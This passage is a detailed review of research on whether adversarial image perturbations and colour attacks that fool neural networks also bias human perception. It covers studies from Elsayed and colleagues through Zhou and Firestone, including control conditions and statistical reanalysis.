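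Watanabe and colleagues propose to keep hue fixed during training and vary only saturation, brightness, contrast and sharpness. The model then sees many lighting conditions but never learns that "red" can mean blue. They also tested this on a harder choice between red and pink objects, which have similar hues and differ mostly in the properties that the training varies:

| Training | Success in ordinary light | Success under attack |
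|---|---|---|
| No added variation | 65.0% | 20.0% |
| Random variation, including hue | 50.0% | 37.5% |
| Random variation with hue fixed | 82.5% | 72.5% |

Each percentage comes from 40 trials. The improvement under attack, from 20.0% to 72.5%, is far larger than chance would explain. The drop in ordinary light, from 65.0% to 50.0%, is a difference of only six trials and could be due to chance, though it is consistent with the larger drop in the red-or-blue task.

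Under attack, the undefended model failed 32 times in the red-or-pink task. Only 12 of those failures involved grasping the wrong colour; in most, the robot could not complete the movement. With hue fixed in training, the model failed 11 times, always by choosing the wrong colour, so the defence had restored the movement but not full colour discrimination. The defence also worked less well on a second model, π0.5, which succeeded in only about half of the red-or-blue trials even under ordinary light.

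Ignoring colour keeps a model from being misled by it but also prevents the model from following instructions that depend on colour. Human colour constancy largely avoids this trade-off, because people can discount a colour change that affects two surfaces and still use the difference in colour between them. The robot's cameras had a crude equivalent, automatic white balance, which adjusts a whole image to offset the colour of the light. It was on throughout the physical experiments but did not protect the undefended model.

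Watanabe and colleagues tested no people, and a person might also struggle under some of these lights. Suppose a red ball reflects (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) of the light in the red, green and blue channels, and a pink one reflects (0.9, 0.6, 0.7). Under a pure red lamp, the eye receives (0.8, 0, 0) from the red ball and (0.9, 0, 0) from the pink one. The balls then differ only slightly in brightness, and colour constancy can't recover the rest of the difference because it is absent from the reflected light. If people did the same task using the robot's camera images, the experiment could separate the errors that the lamp makes unavoidable from those specific to the model.

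## Adversarial images shown to people for a fraction of a second

In 2018, Elsayed and colleagues calculated a separate perturbation for each photograph to make neural networks give a chosen wrong answer, then showed the altered photographs to people for about a fifteenth of a second. People made more mistakes on these pictures than on the controls, and their guesses leaned toward the chosen answer. But the perturbations changed colour and brightness together, so the study is only indirect evidence about colour.

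### Why the pictures appeared so briefly

Given enough time, people can tell a cat from a dog almost perfectly, so a perturbation that made a cat look slightly more like a dog would not change their answers. When people see pictures very briefly, they make mistakes even on unaltered ones, so the same perturbation can change how many mistakes they make.

The other reason for the short exposure was to make the brain work more like the networks in the study, which had only forward connections. In the brain, signals from the eye first travel forward through a series of visual areas. Later areas then send signals, called feedback, to earlier ones, and neurons within an area also influence each other. Neuroscientists call both of these recurrent processing. Elsayed and colleagues reasoned that a short exposure would limit recurrent processing, so the same perturbation might affect both the brain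 and the networks.

### One perturbation for ten networks

The researchers relied on adversarial images transferring from networks to people, meaning that images made to fool networks would also affect human observers. Earlier work had shown that an image optimised to fool five networks is more likely to fool a sixth than an image optimised to fool only one. Some evidence also hinted that people can recognise meaningful features in images that transfer well. When other researchers altered a photograph of a cat so that a network labelled it "computer" even after the picture was rotated or rescaled, it gained features that looked computer-like to people.

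The attack therefore used ten ImageNet networks at once, built to six different designs. For each network k, Pₖ(t) is the total probability of the ImageNet classes in the target category t. The attack raised a combined probability proportional to the geometric mean:

P(t) ∝ (P₁(t) × P₂(t) × … × P₁₀(t))^(1/10)

A geometric mean is low if any one network's probability is very low. For two networks with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.001, the ordinary average is about 0.45 but the geometric mean is 0.03. The attack therefore could not succeed by fooling only a few of the networks.

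Each step of the attack changed pixel values by up to 2. For the main test, the researchers kept only pictures that fooled all ten networks.

They also placed a "retinal layer" in front of the networks to imitate the eye, which sees fine detail only near the centre of gaze. Viewers would sit 61 cm from a picture 15.24 cm wide, so the layer could work out how far each point lay from the centre of gaze:

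θ = arctan(r / 61)

Here r is the distance in centimetres from the middle of the picture. At the midpoint of each edge, r is 7.62 and θ is about 7.1°. The layer blurred the picture more as θ increased, by amounts based on measurements of the macaque visual system. This made the attack less likely to depend on detail too fine for the viewer to see.

Elsayed and colleagues suspected that both the blurring and the number of networks mattered. Their evidence was one photograph of a cat that already looked rather like a dog. The altered version looked less like a dog when they removed the blurring or used fewer networks. Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, largely the same team, later concluded in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (2023) that the blurring was not essential. They could not detect a reliably strong increase in the images' effect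 on people when it was included.

### The task and its controls

Thirty-eight people from the researchers' own institute took part. Each session used one pair of answers: cat or dog, spider or snake, or broccoli or cabbage. After a few practice trials with long exposures and feedback, every trial ran as follows:

- A cross marked the centre of the screen for 500 to 1,000 milliseconds.
- The picture appeared for 63 milliseconds (71 in some sessions).
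- Ten high-contrast random patterns, called masks, replaced it for 20 milliseconds each.
- The observer pressed one of two buttons within about two and a half seconds.

Each observer completed between 140 and 950 trials, which came in four conditions:

| Condition | What the observer saw |
|---|---|
| Clean | a photograph of one of the two categories |
| Attacked | the photograph with a perturbation of ε = 32 toward the other category |
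| Flipped | the photograph with the same perturbation turned upside down |
| False choice | a photograph of something else, such as an aeroplane, with a perturbation of ε = 40 toward one of the two answers |

The researchers squeezed the pixel values of the photographs into the range from 40 to 215 to leave room for the perturbations. This reduced the contrast of even the clean pictures by nearly a third, which probably made them harder to recognise. A perturbation of ε = 32 is large within that range, and the researchers chose it to be noticeable.

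If people do worse on attacked pictures than on clean ones, that shows only that the perturbation does some harm, as any strong noise might. The flipped condition controls for this by using a perturbation with the same colours, strength and texture as the attack, but no longer lined up with the object. If people do worse on the attacked pictures than on the flipped ones, the amount of noise alone can't explain the difference.

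The false choice tests whether a perturbation biases people toward its target answer. Neither answer is correct, so seeing the aeroplane clearly doesn't help. Half the pictures are perturbed toward each answer, so someone who always pressed "dog" would match the target 50% of the time. A match rate above 50% means that the perturbation influenced people's choices.

### Results for networks and people

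The researchers first tested the pictures on two networks that were not used to make them, one of which had been adversarially trained. The attack produced the target answer between 57% and 89% of the time, while the flipped perturbation did so at most 1.5% of the time. The first four rows below show how often the two networks still answered correctly. The last two rows count the people whose accuracy was lower on attacked pictures.

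| | Cat or dog | Spider or snake | Broccoli or cabbage |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, flipped | 93% | 91% | 85% |
| ResNet-50, attacked | 8.7% | 9.4% | 13% |
| Adversarially trained Inception-v3, flipped | 95% | 92% | 94% |
| Adversarially trained Inception-v3, attacked | 6.0% | 6.9% | 17% |
| People less accurate on attacked than on clean | 29 of 35 | 19 of 24 | 21 of 32 |
| People less accurate on attacked than on flipped | 22 of 35 | 16 of 24 | 23 of 32 |

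For cats and dogs, the comparison with clean pictures is convincing. The comparison with flipped pictures is weaker if we only count how many people did worse on the adversarial ones. If each of the 35 people had been equally likely to do worse on either kind, 22 or more would still have done worse on the adversarial pictures about 9% of the time. But this count ignores the size of each person's difference. When Elsayed and colleagues compared average accuracy over all trials, the difference was highly significant for pets and vegetables (p < 0.001) and borderline for spiders and snakes (p = 0.05).

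The 2018 paper shows the human accuracies only in graphs. Veerabadran and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that the error rate was 4 to 9 percentage points higher on attacked pictures than on flipped ones (95% confidence interval). Their analysis appears to treat 91 sets of scores as independent, although they came from 38 people, many of whom did more than one pair of categories, so the true uncertainty is probably somewhat larger.

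Even 9 points is small compared with the 72 to 89 points the networks lost. The data support the claim that people and convolutional networks (CNNs) share some sensitivity to the same perturbations, which is narrower than the "remarkable similarities between failure cases of CNNs and human vision" that Elsayed and colleagues describe. Reznik and colleagues make a similar point about later experiments: an image can transfer between two systems that correspond only in part, so transfer does not show that the systems have the same boundaries between categories.

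In the false-choice condition, people picked the target more than half the time for all three pairs. The bias was strongest for spiders and snakes and weakest for vegetables. It was significant only among people who answered quickly. The researchers suggest that people answered quickly when the perturbation had made them more confident, but people may also answer quickly when guessing from a first impression.

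In one example of a label error, one of four observers called a clean picture of a spider a snake, and four of six called the attacked version a snake. These samples are far too small to establish anything about that picture, and the researchers presumably chose it because the attack worked well on it.

### Whether the attack hid the object or changed it

Veerabadran and colleagues list several weaknesses in the original experiment. One is that the perturbation may have covered the parts of the picture that people needed to identify the object. In a picture of a cat, for example, it might disrupt the outline of the ears, while the flipped perturbation falls on the carpet. People would then make more mistakes on the picture with the unflipped perturbation even if nothing in it looked like a dog. The flipped control can't rule this out, because flipping moves the perturbation away from the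 features it was designed to change.

Another weakness is that participants could answer only "cat" or "dog". Someone who could no longer see a cat had to press "dog", even if the picture looked more like a fox or like nothing at all. The extra errors therefore don't show that the picture looked like the target.

The false-choice condition answers much of this objection. If the perturbation only hid parts of an aeroplane, observers would have no obvious reason to prefer "dog" when the attack targeted dogs and "cat" when it targeted cats. However, this condition used a stronger perturbation and offered no correct answer. It therefore shows that a perturbation can bias a forced guess, but not how many of the mistakes on perturbed images of cats and dogs came from the same bias.

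Veerabadran and colleagues also repeated the cat-and-dog test online with 50 people and no time limit. The error rate was 13.5% for adversarial pictures and 8.9% for controls. They accept that the perturbation may have caused some of the original effect by hiding detail, since extra time can't restore an outline that the perturbation has destroyed.

The 4.6-point difference without a time limit is within the 4 to 9 point range for brief viewing, so a large part of the effect may not depend on brief viewing. This comparison is rough, because the online test used different people and screens and only one pair of categories. Either hidden detail accounts for much of the effect, or people remain slightly biased when they can look for longer. The same team later tested the second possibility with pairs of altered images.

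The untimed test also helps show whether the attack changed what the pictures depicted. If the perturbation had turned cats into dogs, people with plenty of time should have called most of them dogs. Elsayed and colleagues had said that such people generally would not, and in the later test people were right about 86.5% of the attacked pictures. Most pictures therefore kept their category, although an average can't rule out that a few became ambiguous.

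### Does feedback protect people?

Elsayed and colleagues thought that recurrent processing might explain why their images affected people mainly under time pressure. They suggested that this feedback may make people more robust in general, in which case engineers might copy it. Alternatively, they suggested, people with unlimited time may be just as vulnerable, but to different images, which an attacker can't find using networks without feedback.

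Both versions assume that a brief exposure followed by a mask limits recurrent processing. Xie, Singer and colleagues (2025) provide recent support for this in *Recurrence affects the geometry of visual representations across the ventral visual stream*. They recorded brain activity while people viewed 24 pictures of everyday objects, each followed by a mask after either 17 or 600 milliseconds. They then tested how well a computer could identify the object from the brain activity. Signals that identified the object first appeared after about 70 milliseconds in both conditions, but from about 110 milliseconds on, the early mask made the object harder to identify. We would expect this pattern if the mask interrupts later processing but spares the first forward sweep.

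The same timings suggest that the 2018 masks came too late to prevent all recurrent processing. The masks began 63 or 71 milliseconds after the picture appeared. If their signals also took about 70 milliseconds to register, they would have arrived roughly 135 to 140 milliseconds after the picture appeared, when some recurrent processing was already under way.

Researchers also disagree about how masks work. *Beyond core object recognition*, a study of partly hidden objects, sets out three explanations. In the first, signals from the mask travel through a faster forward pathway and catch up with those from the picture. In the second, the mask disrupts feedback from later areas. In the third, neurons responding to the mask suppress their neighbours. The second and third both involve recurrent processing, but only the second involves feedback between areas.

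*The role of feedback in visual masking and visual processing* argues that feedback does not cause visual masking. A mask that follows a picture suppresses a burst of activity that neurons produce when the picture disappears. The timing of this burst depends on how long the picture was shown, but according to the review, the timing of feedback should not. On this view, the 2018 masks made the pictures harder to see but didn't make the brain work like a network without feedback.

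Even if masks limit feedback, feedback may not protect people from attacks. In the supplement to their 2023 paper, *Strong and Precise Modulation of Human Percepts via Robustified ANNs*, Gaziv and colleagues showed people pictures attacked with adversarially trained networks and varied the exposure from 17 to 800 milliseconds. The share of disrupted answers stayed largely stable, even though 800 milliseconds leaves plenty of time for feedback. The perturbations were not especially large, with a typical change of about 13 on the 0 to 255 scale.

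Computer models with recurrent connections give the feedback explanation little further support. Maniquet, Op de Beeck and Costantino (2025), in *Recurrent issues with deep neural network models of visual recognition*, compared 15 networks with people who saw cluttered, partly covered or scrambled pictures for 50 milliseconds. Half the experiments used masks. Recurrent connections helped networks approach human accuracy, but no more than extra forward layers did. Larger recurrent networks also matched people's particular confusions less well. This suggests that adding feedback alone may not make a network behave like a person, but it doesn't refute the feedback explanation, because the pictures weren't adversarial and artificial recurrence only crudely copies the brain's.

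### How much of the effect could come from colour

The attack could change red, green and blue separately by up to ε, and no condition isolated the colour part of the perturbation. Nor do the papers report how much of the change was in colour. Pestana, Akhtar and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Perturbations Prevail in the Y-Channel of the YCbCr Color Space*, give an idea of what to expect. They ran three standard attacks on 5,000 ImageNet photographs and split each perturbation into one brightness channel, Y, and two colour channels, Cb and Cr. For one strong attack on ResNet-50, the average sizes were:

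| Channel | Size of change |
|---|---|
| Y (brightness) | 9.09 |
| Cb (blue against brightness) | 5.98 |
| Cr (red against brightness) | 6.10 |

An attack that changed red, green and blue independently would change Y, Cb and Cr almost equally. For a typical change of 1 in each colour, the standard conversion formulas give about 0.67 for Y, 0.62 for Cb and 0.66 for Cr. The real attacks were therefore biased towards brightness, but they still changed colour a good deal. Pestana and colleagues also found that perturbations confined to Y fooled networks more often than ordinary perturbations of the same size. The 2018 perturbations were made using ten networks at once and may have had a different balance of brightness and colour, but they very probably changed both.

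The published algorithm for the retinal layer blurs the image according to distance from the centre of gaze. It has no step for colour, so it does not separate luminance from chrominance or remove fine colour detail that people can't see. Elsayed and colleagues mention the eye's uneven sensitivity to colour as a difference between human and machine vision, but they did not model it. Some of the perturbation may therefore have consisted of colour detail that affected the networks but was invisible to the observers.

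The researchers removed photographs in which overall colour or brightness gave away the category, including those of pets on large green lawns, because nearly all of those pets were dogs. This kept observers from learning to associate green with dogs, but the attack could still add green. The networks were trained on ordinary ImageNet photographs, including ones with lawns, and a change of 32 is enough to give a picture a visible tint.

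The flipped control turned the perturbation upside down, which leaves its average colour unchanged. If the attack had worked by tinting the whole picture green, the flipped version would have caused about as many mistakes. An overall tint therefore can't easily explain the difference of 4 to 9 points, though colour in particular places still could. The false-choice condition had no flipped version, so a tint could have contributed to the bias there.

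The researchers informally described the perturbations as breaking up some edges, strengthening others, altering textures and changing dark areas, where a small change is easier to see. Most of these changes involve contrast between light and dark. But the researchers ran no controlled test of how the images affected viewers, and people tend to describe what they notice most easily.

Experiments on very brief viewing give another reason to doubt that fine colour detail had much effect. Del Viva, Punzi and Shevell (2016), in *Chromatic Information and Feature Detection in Fast Visual Analysis*, reduced photographs to sparse sketches made of tiny patterns. Some sketches varied only in luminance, and others only between isoluminant red and green. Each appeared for 20 milliseconds before a mask, and three observers then chose which of two pictures it had come from. They did well with the luminance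 sketches but no better than chance with the colour ones. They could still tell large patches of plain colour apart, so they were able to see colour in that time.

Del Viva and colleagues cite earlier work in which adding colour did not significantly help people recognise scenes from detail finer than 4 cycles per degree of vision. A cycle is one full alternation, such as a red stripe and a green stripe. The 2018 pictures were 256 pixels wide and covered 14.2°, so each cycle at that limit would be about 4.5 pixels wide. Colour changes finer than this probably had little influence on the observers. Broader patches of colour could have influenced them, since people do see those at a glance. The sketches were also an unusual test because they had much lower contrast in colour than in luminance.

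How quickly people respond may matter too. Delorme and colleagues showed pictures for 32 milliseconds and found that people don't rely on colour for very quick categorisation. *Animal Detection in Natural Images* contrasts this with other experiments, in which colour seemed to help more when people took over 400 milliseconds to respond. In the false-choice condition, the bias appeared in the quicker answers, where colour would be expected to matter less. This is suggestive at best, because the tasks differed and "quick" meant only quicker than the other answers in the same experiment.

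A direct test would split each 2018 perturbation into a luminance part and a colour part and show each alone, with its own flipped control. The colour part might no longer fool the networks, as happened when Ho and Wookey removed the brightness from their attack. A fairer test would therefore generate the perturbations with luminance held fixed and keep only images that fooled networks not used to generate them. It would also need to set isoluminance separately for each observer, as Del Viva and colleagues did, because people differ in the balance of red and green that they see as equally bright.

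## Adversarial images that people can study for as long as they like

People with plenty of time usually name the object in an adversarial image correctly, so a weaker influence can't be detected from their labels. Veerabadran and colleagues therefore kept two altered copies of one photograph on the screen and asked people which looked more like, for example, a cat. People chose the copy expected from the attack slightly more often than chance, even when no pixel value had changed by more than 2. Other researchers have found much larger effects with stronger perturbations or very small pictures.

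### Two altered copies of one photograph

Both copies show the same object, so recognising it doesn't help anyone choose between them. If the photograph shows an omelette, neither copy looks like a cat, and someone unaffected by the perturbation would pick each copy half the time.

The researchers ran three experiments of this kind, numbered 2 to 4 (Experiment 1 used brief viewing). For each, they recruited nearly 400 participants online, about 100 for each target class or pair of classes. Each person made 96 choices and answered eight check questions with obvious answers. The attack used six networks at once, with ε set to 2, 4, 8 or 16. It had to keep working when the picture was rotated, resized or shifted, because people would view it on different screens and from different distances.

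| Experiment | First copy | Second copy | Choices that followed the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | a cat, perturbed to look more cat-like to the networks | the same cat, perturbed to look less cat-like | 53% to 55% |
| 3 | another object, perturbed toward "cat" | the same object, with that perturbation flipped left to right | 55% to 57% |
| 4 | another object, perturbed toward "cat" | the same object, perturbed toward "truck" | 55% to 57% |

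Cats and trucks here represent all the classes in the experiments. The last column gives 95% confidence intervals for the average over the four values of ε.

The attack in Experiment 2 might simply sharpen one copy of the image and blur the other. That could explain the result, because a sharp cat looks more like a cat than a blurred one does.

That explanation works less well in Experiment 3, because making an omelette look sharper doesn't make it look more like a cat. Both copies also contain the same perturbation, with the same strength, texture and average colour. However, the perturbation lines up with the object in only one copy, which may be why people in a separate test found that copy more distorted. The researchers report that distortion did not explain the choices in Experiment 3, but this conclusion depends on an extra analysis.

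Experiment 4 removes the problem by asking two questions about the same pair. In some blocks of trials people chose the more cat-like copy, and in others the more truck-like one. Suppose people like the "cat" copy for some irrelevant reason, such as sharpness, and pick it 70% of the time whatever the question. Their choices match the attack on 70% of the "cat" trials but only 30% of the "truck" trials, which averages 50%. To score above 50%, people must change their choices with the question. This makes Experiment 4 the strongest of the three tests, although asking which of two omelettes looks more like a truck is strange, and people may have interpreted the question differently.

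### Two choices in a hundred

At ε = 2, people in Experiment 4 followed the attack on 52% of trials, two percentage points above the 50% expected from guessing. A network that the researchers had not used to make the images followed the attack on 85.3% of trials, about 35 points above chance.

If each person's 96 choices were spread evenly over the four values of ε, 24 of them were at ε = 2. The effect is then about half a choice per person, too small to detect in one participant. Over 389 people it comes to roughly 190 extra choices out of 9,300, more than chance would plausibly produce (p = 0.002 after correction for multiple tests). The bias grew with ε and appeared for every class in all three experiments. The effects of individual pairs in Experiment 4 roughly followed a bell curve, so a few unusual pictures don't seem to explain the bias.

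These results show that the alterations bias people's choices in a particular direction, not that they make people mislabel the images. Someone can pick the left-hand omelette as more cat-like while still seeing two omelettes. When the researchers showed people one altered image at a time and asked what it was, people made relatively few mistakes, even at ε = 16. Two of the researchers, Elsayed and Mozer, also report in *Images altered to trick machine vision can influence humans too* (2024) that participants typically felt they were choosing arbitrarily.

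Deliberate reasoning could still have contributed to people's choices at the larger values of ε. The instructions asked people for their own judgement but also told them that the researchers would compare their answers with a machine's. With unlimited time, someone could search for a furry-looking patch and choose that copy. If many people did this, more conspicuous perturbations should have had more influence, but Veerabadran and colleagues found no credible evidence of that. Such a search would also be hard at ε = 2.

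### Edges in the perturbations

The researchers then tried to find out which features of the perturbations influenced people. They compared convolutional networks, which use small local filters, with self-attention networks, which cut the picture into patches and let each patch influence all the others. The two kinds had almost the same accuracy on ImageNet, 86.3% and 86.6%.

In a repeat of Experiment 4, people followed the attack on 51.5% of trials when the perturbations came from convolutional networks and 52.5% when they came from self-attention networks. Both figures are reliably above chance, but the difference between them could be due to chance (p = 0.062). Experiment 5 compared the two directly by asking 396 people to choose the more cat-like of two copies of an image, both perturbed toward "cat", one using a convolutional network and the other a self-attention network. They preferred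 the self-attention copies by 10 to 13 percentage points (95% confidence interval).

The self-attention networks had a somewhat stronger shape bias, 46.9% against 41.7%, and their perturbations appeared to follow the outlines of objects more closely. To measure this, the researchers smoothed each perturbation while preserving strong edges, ran a standard edge detector, and counted the edge points. They found more in the self-attention perturbations. People also tended to prefer the copy with more edge points, but the rank correlation was only 0.16, so edge counts explain roughly 3% (0.16 squared) of the variation in the ranking. Noise in people's choices lowers that figure, but other features must matter too.

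In *Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations*, Menn, Feng and colleagues (2023) give another reason to consider the role of shape. A perturbation made with one network usually looks like noise, but the object's outline emerged when they averaged 2,700 perturbations of each photograph, made with 270 networks and ten slightly noisy copies of the picture. People who saw only the averaged perturbation, with its contrast increased, picked the right object from 20 classes 80.7% of the time, compared with 5% for guessing.

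This was an untargeted attack, so the outline showed the original object in reverse contrast, as if to cancel it. The result shows that perturbations made with many networks can contain shapes that people recognise, though not that a perturbation toward "cat" contains a cat. The attack in Experiments 2 to 4 also combined several networks.

### How much of the bias could come from colour

An edge can be a step in luminance, in colour or in both, and the edge count did not distinguish between these. None of Experiments 2 to 5 separated the colour part of the perturbation from the brightness part. People see fine edges much better in luminance than in colour, so the link with edges suggests that luminance accounted for most of the effect, but this is an inference.

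Tests on networks support this. Pestana and colleagues found that ordinary attacks change brightness more than colour. *Towards Transferable Adversarial Attacks with Centralized Perturbation* (2023) describes an attack that normally puts most of its perturbation into brightness. Moving more of the perturbation into either colour channel made the images fool other networks less often. To influence people, a perturbation must also transfer from the network it was designed on, so colour may be a poor way to fool them too, though people could differ from networks in this respect.

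The small size of the perturbations does not rule colour out. Take a mid-grey patch with all three values at 128:

| Change | Distance in CIELAB |
|---|---|
| red, green and blue all raised by 2 | 0.8 |
| red and blue raised by 2, green lowered by 2 | 2.8 |

Although ε is 2 for both changes, the second gives the patch a faint magenta tint and is more than three times as large to the eye. Such a tint might be visible over a broad area, but in single pixels it would mostly blur away.

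An overall tint could also have affected Experiment 4. If the attack made the "sheep" copies slightly greener than the "chair" copies, people might have chosen the greener copy as more sheep-like and the other as more chair-like. Asking both questions doesn't prevent this, because the tint would favour a different copy for each. In Experiment 3, the two copies had the same average colour and the bias was about as large as in Experiment 4, so an overall tint isn't needed to explain the results. Colours in particular places could still have contributed.

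### Stronger perturbations from adversarially trained networks

Gaziv and colleagues produced far larger effects in 2023, when they showed participants one picture at a time and gave them nine possible answers, such as dog, frog and crab. They made the perturbations with versions of ResNet-50, some ordinary and some adversarially trained. Each picture appeared for 200 milliseconds with no mask after it, and the 119 participants could take as long as they liked to answer. Longer exposures of up to 800 milliseconds had similar effects.

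Their limit applied to the perturbation as a whole. With pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, they squared all 150,528 changes, added them up and took the square root. The result could be at most 30 in the main comparisons, which allows a typical change per value of

30 / √150,528 ≈ 0.077

or about 20 on the 0 to 255 scale. Some values could change much more if others changed less. Two different ImageNet photographs are typically about 130 apart on the same measure.

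At this limit, about 90% of people's answers no longer matched the original object when the perturbation came from an adversarially trained network. When the attack targeted a specific answer, people gave that answer 60% of the time, compared with 11% expected from guessing. These responses count as label errors under the usual scoring rule, and the targeted ones also show directional bias.

The size of the change doesn't explain the result by itself. Perturbations of the same size from the ordinary network had no targeted effect on people, and blending in part of a real photograph of the target class, up to the same limit, had none either. The perturbations from the adversarially trained network must therefore include changes that matter to people. People were still harder to fool than a second network trained in the same way. The same rate of disruption typically required a perturbation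 about twice as large for people.

It is less clear whether people were wrong about these pictures. Changes of about 20 per value are large enough to add parts of another animal, and if the attack adds a frog's eye to a dog, "frog" is a reasonable answer. The similar results at 800 milliseconds fit this reading, because looking longer would not remove an eye that is in the picture.

The results also don't mean that adversarially trained networks categorise pictures as people do. Reznik and colleagues generated images on which such networks disagreed and let people study the images without a time limit. Seventeen other adversarially trained networks matched a person's choice 67.3% of the time on average, while two people matched each other 81.3% of the time.

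Gaziv and colleagues let the attack change red, green and blue freely and did not test the effect of colour separately. Some targets, such as frogs and fish, have typical colours or surroundings, so a tint could have helped steer people's answers towards them. But perturbations made with an ordinary network can also use such colours, and those did not steer people's answers.

### Mistakes on attacked CIFAR-10 images

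Bartoldson and colleagues labelled CIFAR-10 images with smaller perturbations (ε = 8). Three people did the labelling, working at their own pace over several days. Their estimated accuracy of about 90% includes 7,371 images that they did not label but that were counted as correct. They were right on about 1,675 of the 2,629 images they did label, or 64%. According to the paper, that is 25% below their accuracy on the unaltered versions.

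In about 280 of the images, most of the human labellers gave the same wrong answer as the network. The paper calls these images "deceptive" and shows examples in which the wrong animal is plainly visible. These images are the clearest sign in this group of studies that people with unlimited time can make the same mistake as a network.

Several features of the study make the rate of mistakes hard to generalise. The labellers were members of the research team, so they knew that an attack had altered the images. They saw only images that had fooled a very resistant network, which probably include most of the images that would fool people. They also labelled each attacked image just before its unaltered version, so the first look may have made the second easier. The study had no control with a flipped perturbation, so some of the mistakes may have come from noise that hid the object, especially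 as such small pictures contain little detail.

Colour could matter more here than in larger pictures, because people can see the colour of single pixels once the picture is enlarged. At ε = 8, the magenta shift on mid-grey grows to about 11 CIELAB units, which is easy to see. But the attack changed colour and brightness together, and the labellers never saw images in which only one of the two had changed.

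### Brain responses to perturbed images

A perturbation might affect the brain without changing anyone's answer. In *Representation of white- and black-box adversarial examples in deep neural networks and humans*, Han, Yoon and colleagues (2019) looked for this with functional MRI, which tracks brain activity through changes in blood oxygen. Fourteen people saw 48 pictures for 300 milliseconds each, unaltered, with random noise, and after two attacks that made an ordinary network label them "gibbon". No pixel value could change by more than 48, and one of the attacks stopped as soon as the network produced that label, so many changes were probably much smaller.

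People pressed a button when two pictures in a row were both animate or both inanimate. They were right 97.5% of the time on unaltered pictures, and 97.7% and 96.6% of the time on pictures altered by the two attacks. The task was too easy to reveal a slight bias toward "gibbon", and an animal face that looked more like a gibbon would still have counted as animate.

The brain patterns differed slightly between conditions. Patterns for the attacked pictures resembled the network's internal patterns for unaltered pictures, while patterns for random noise did not. Han and colleagues suggest that early visual areas represent adversarial noise differently and that later ones correct for it. Oddly, though, people's brain patterns for the unaltered pictures did not significantly resemble the network's patterns for the same pictures. The signals were weak, and each condition had its own scanning runs,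 so differences between runs could have produced part of the result.

In *Targeted Perturbations Reveal Brain-Like Local Coding Axes*, McNeal and Ratan Murty (2025) used existing brain scans of four people to fit networks that predict the response of areas that respond most to faces, bodies or scenes. They then searched for small perturbations that would change the predictions, but did not scan anyone looking at the perturbed pictures. Most of these perturbations were limited to 5 on the measure that Gaziv and colleagues limited to 30. A pilot test suggested that people couldn't see perturbations that small.

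Such perturbations drastically changed the predictions of models based on ordinary networks. Larger perturbations were needed for models based on adversarially trained networks, and these visibly added or removed face-like features when the target was the face area. McNeal and Ratan Murty treat these pictures as predictions for future experiments. They also reason that a good model of the brain shouldn't respond strongly to a change people can't see.

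Recordings from monkeys cast doubt on that reasoning. In *Noninvasive precision modulation of high-level neural population activity via natural vision perturbations*, Gaziv, Goulding and colleagues (2025) used electrodes to record from the inferior temporal cortex, a late stage of object vision, in three macaques. They fitted an adversarially trained network to the responses at about ten recording sites and used it to design perturbations meant to raise activity at chosen sites without changing it at the others. In most experiments, the monkeys saw each picture for 100 milliseconds. One site produced between 54 and 294 spikes per second for the unaltered pictures and an average of 514 for the perturbed ones.

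The researchers judged these perturbations by eye and describe them as nearly imperceptible. If they are right, a picture can look almost unchanged and still alter activity deep in the visual system. But the researchers didn't test what monkeys or people would identify in the pictures, so the recordings can't show whether the extra activity would bias a choice. The recordings also can't show whether colour was responsible, because the search adjusted red, green and blue together, as did the attacks in the other two brain studies.

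## People guessing a machine's wrong answer from colour and other simple cues

Someone who knows that a program mislabelled a picture may work out the wrong label from a patch of colour, without misperceiving the picture. Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, asked people to guess such labels and found that they did better than chance. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, reanalysed the data, ran five new experiments, and concluded that much of the agreement between people and machines came from educated guesses based on superficial features such as colour.

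### Eight guessing experiments

Zhou and Firestone recruited 1,800 people online, 200 for each experiment except the last, which had 400. In most experiments, they told people about a machine that names what is in a picture and sometimes gives surprising answers, then asked them to guess its answer.

Half the experiments used the same 48 fooling images, patterns that contain no real object but that a network confidently labels as one. Other researchers had made them in 2015 with an algorithm that repeatedly changes pictures and keeps those a network scores highest for a chosen class. One shows rows of red stitches on a pale background, and the network labelled it a baseball. The other experiments used coloured static, altered handwritten digits, photographs with a patch of noise in one corner, and computer-generated objects with altered textures.

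Zhou and Firestone published the average agreement only for their first experiment. Dujmović and colleagues calculated the rest from the public data:

| Images | Answers offered | Average agreement | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48 fooling images | machine's label or a random one | 74.2% | 50% |
| The same 48 | machine's first or second choice | 61.6% | 50% |
| The same 48 | all 48 labels | 10.1% | 2.1% |
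| The same 48, with the question "What is this?" | all 48 labels | 10.0% | 2.1% |
| 8 pictures of static | which of the 8 fits a given label | 29.0% | 12.5% |
| 100 altered digits | the nine digits other than the original | 16.0% | 11.1% |
| 22 photographs with a noisy patch | machine's label or a random one | 73.5% | 50% |
| 106 objects with altered textures | machine's label or a random one | 59.6% | 50% |

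People agreed with the machine more often than chance in every experiment. Zhou and Firestone conclude that human intuition is a more reliable guide to machine errors than researchers had assumed, and that people and networks use at least some of the same features to label images. They think it unlikely that participants truly recognised most of the images, and compare the experience to seeing a cloud that looks like a dog without looking as if it *is* a dog. A network has to pick a label, so its output can't show that difference.

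They also doubt that people could guess the label when an attack makes tiny changes to every pixel. But they conjecture that the altered pictures will tend to look like the target class to people if the attack is visible, robust and able to fool other systems, and if the system it targets is about as accurate as a person on ordinary images. Many recolouring attacks are easily visible, so these attacks would be a good test of the idea, although they often transfer poorly between networks.

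### How much agreement there was

Zhou and Firestone mostly reported the share of people who beat chance, which ranged from 81% to 98% across experiments. These figures are much higher than the rates at which people agreed with the machine. With 48 images and 48 labels, someone clicking at random would match the machine about once, so Zhou and Firestone counted everyone with two or more matches as above chance, along with half of those with exactly one.

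Dujmović and colleagues worked out how a group of blindfolded people would score on this measure. About 26% would get two or more matches and 37% would get exactly one, so the measure would give

26% + 37% / 2 ≈ 45%

The actual figures were 88% when people guessed the machine's label and 90% when they answered "What is this?". Both are far above 45%, so the agreement was real. But none of the 335 people in those two experiments matched the machine on even half of the images.

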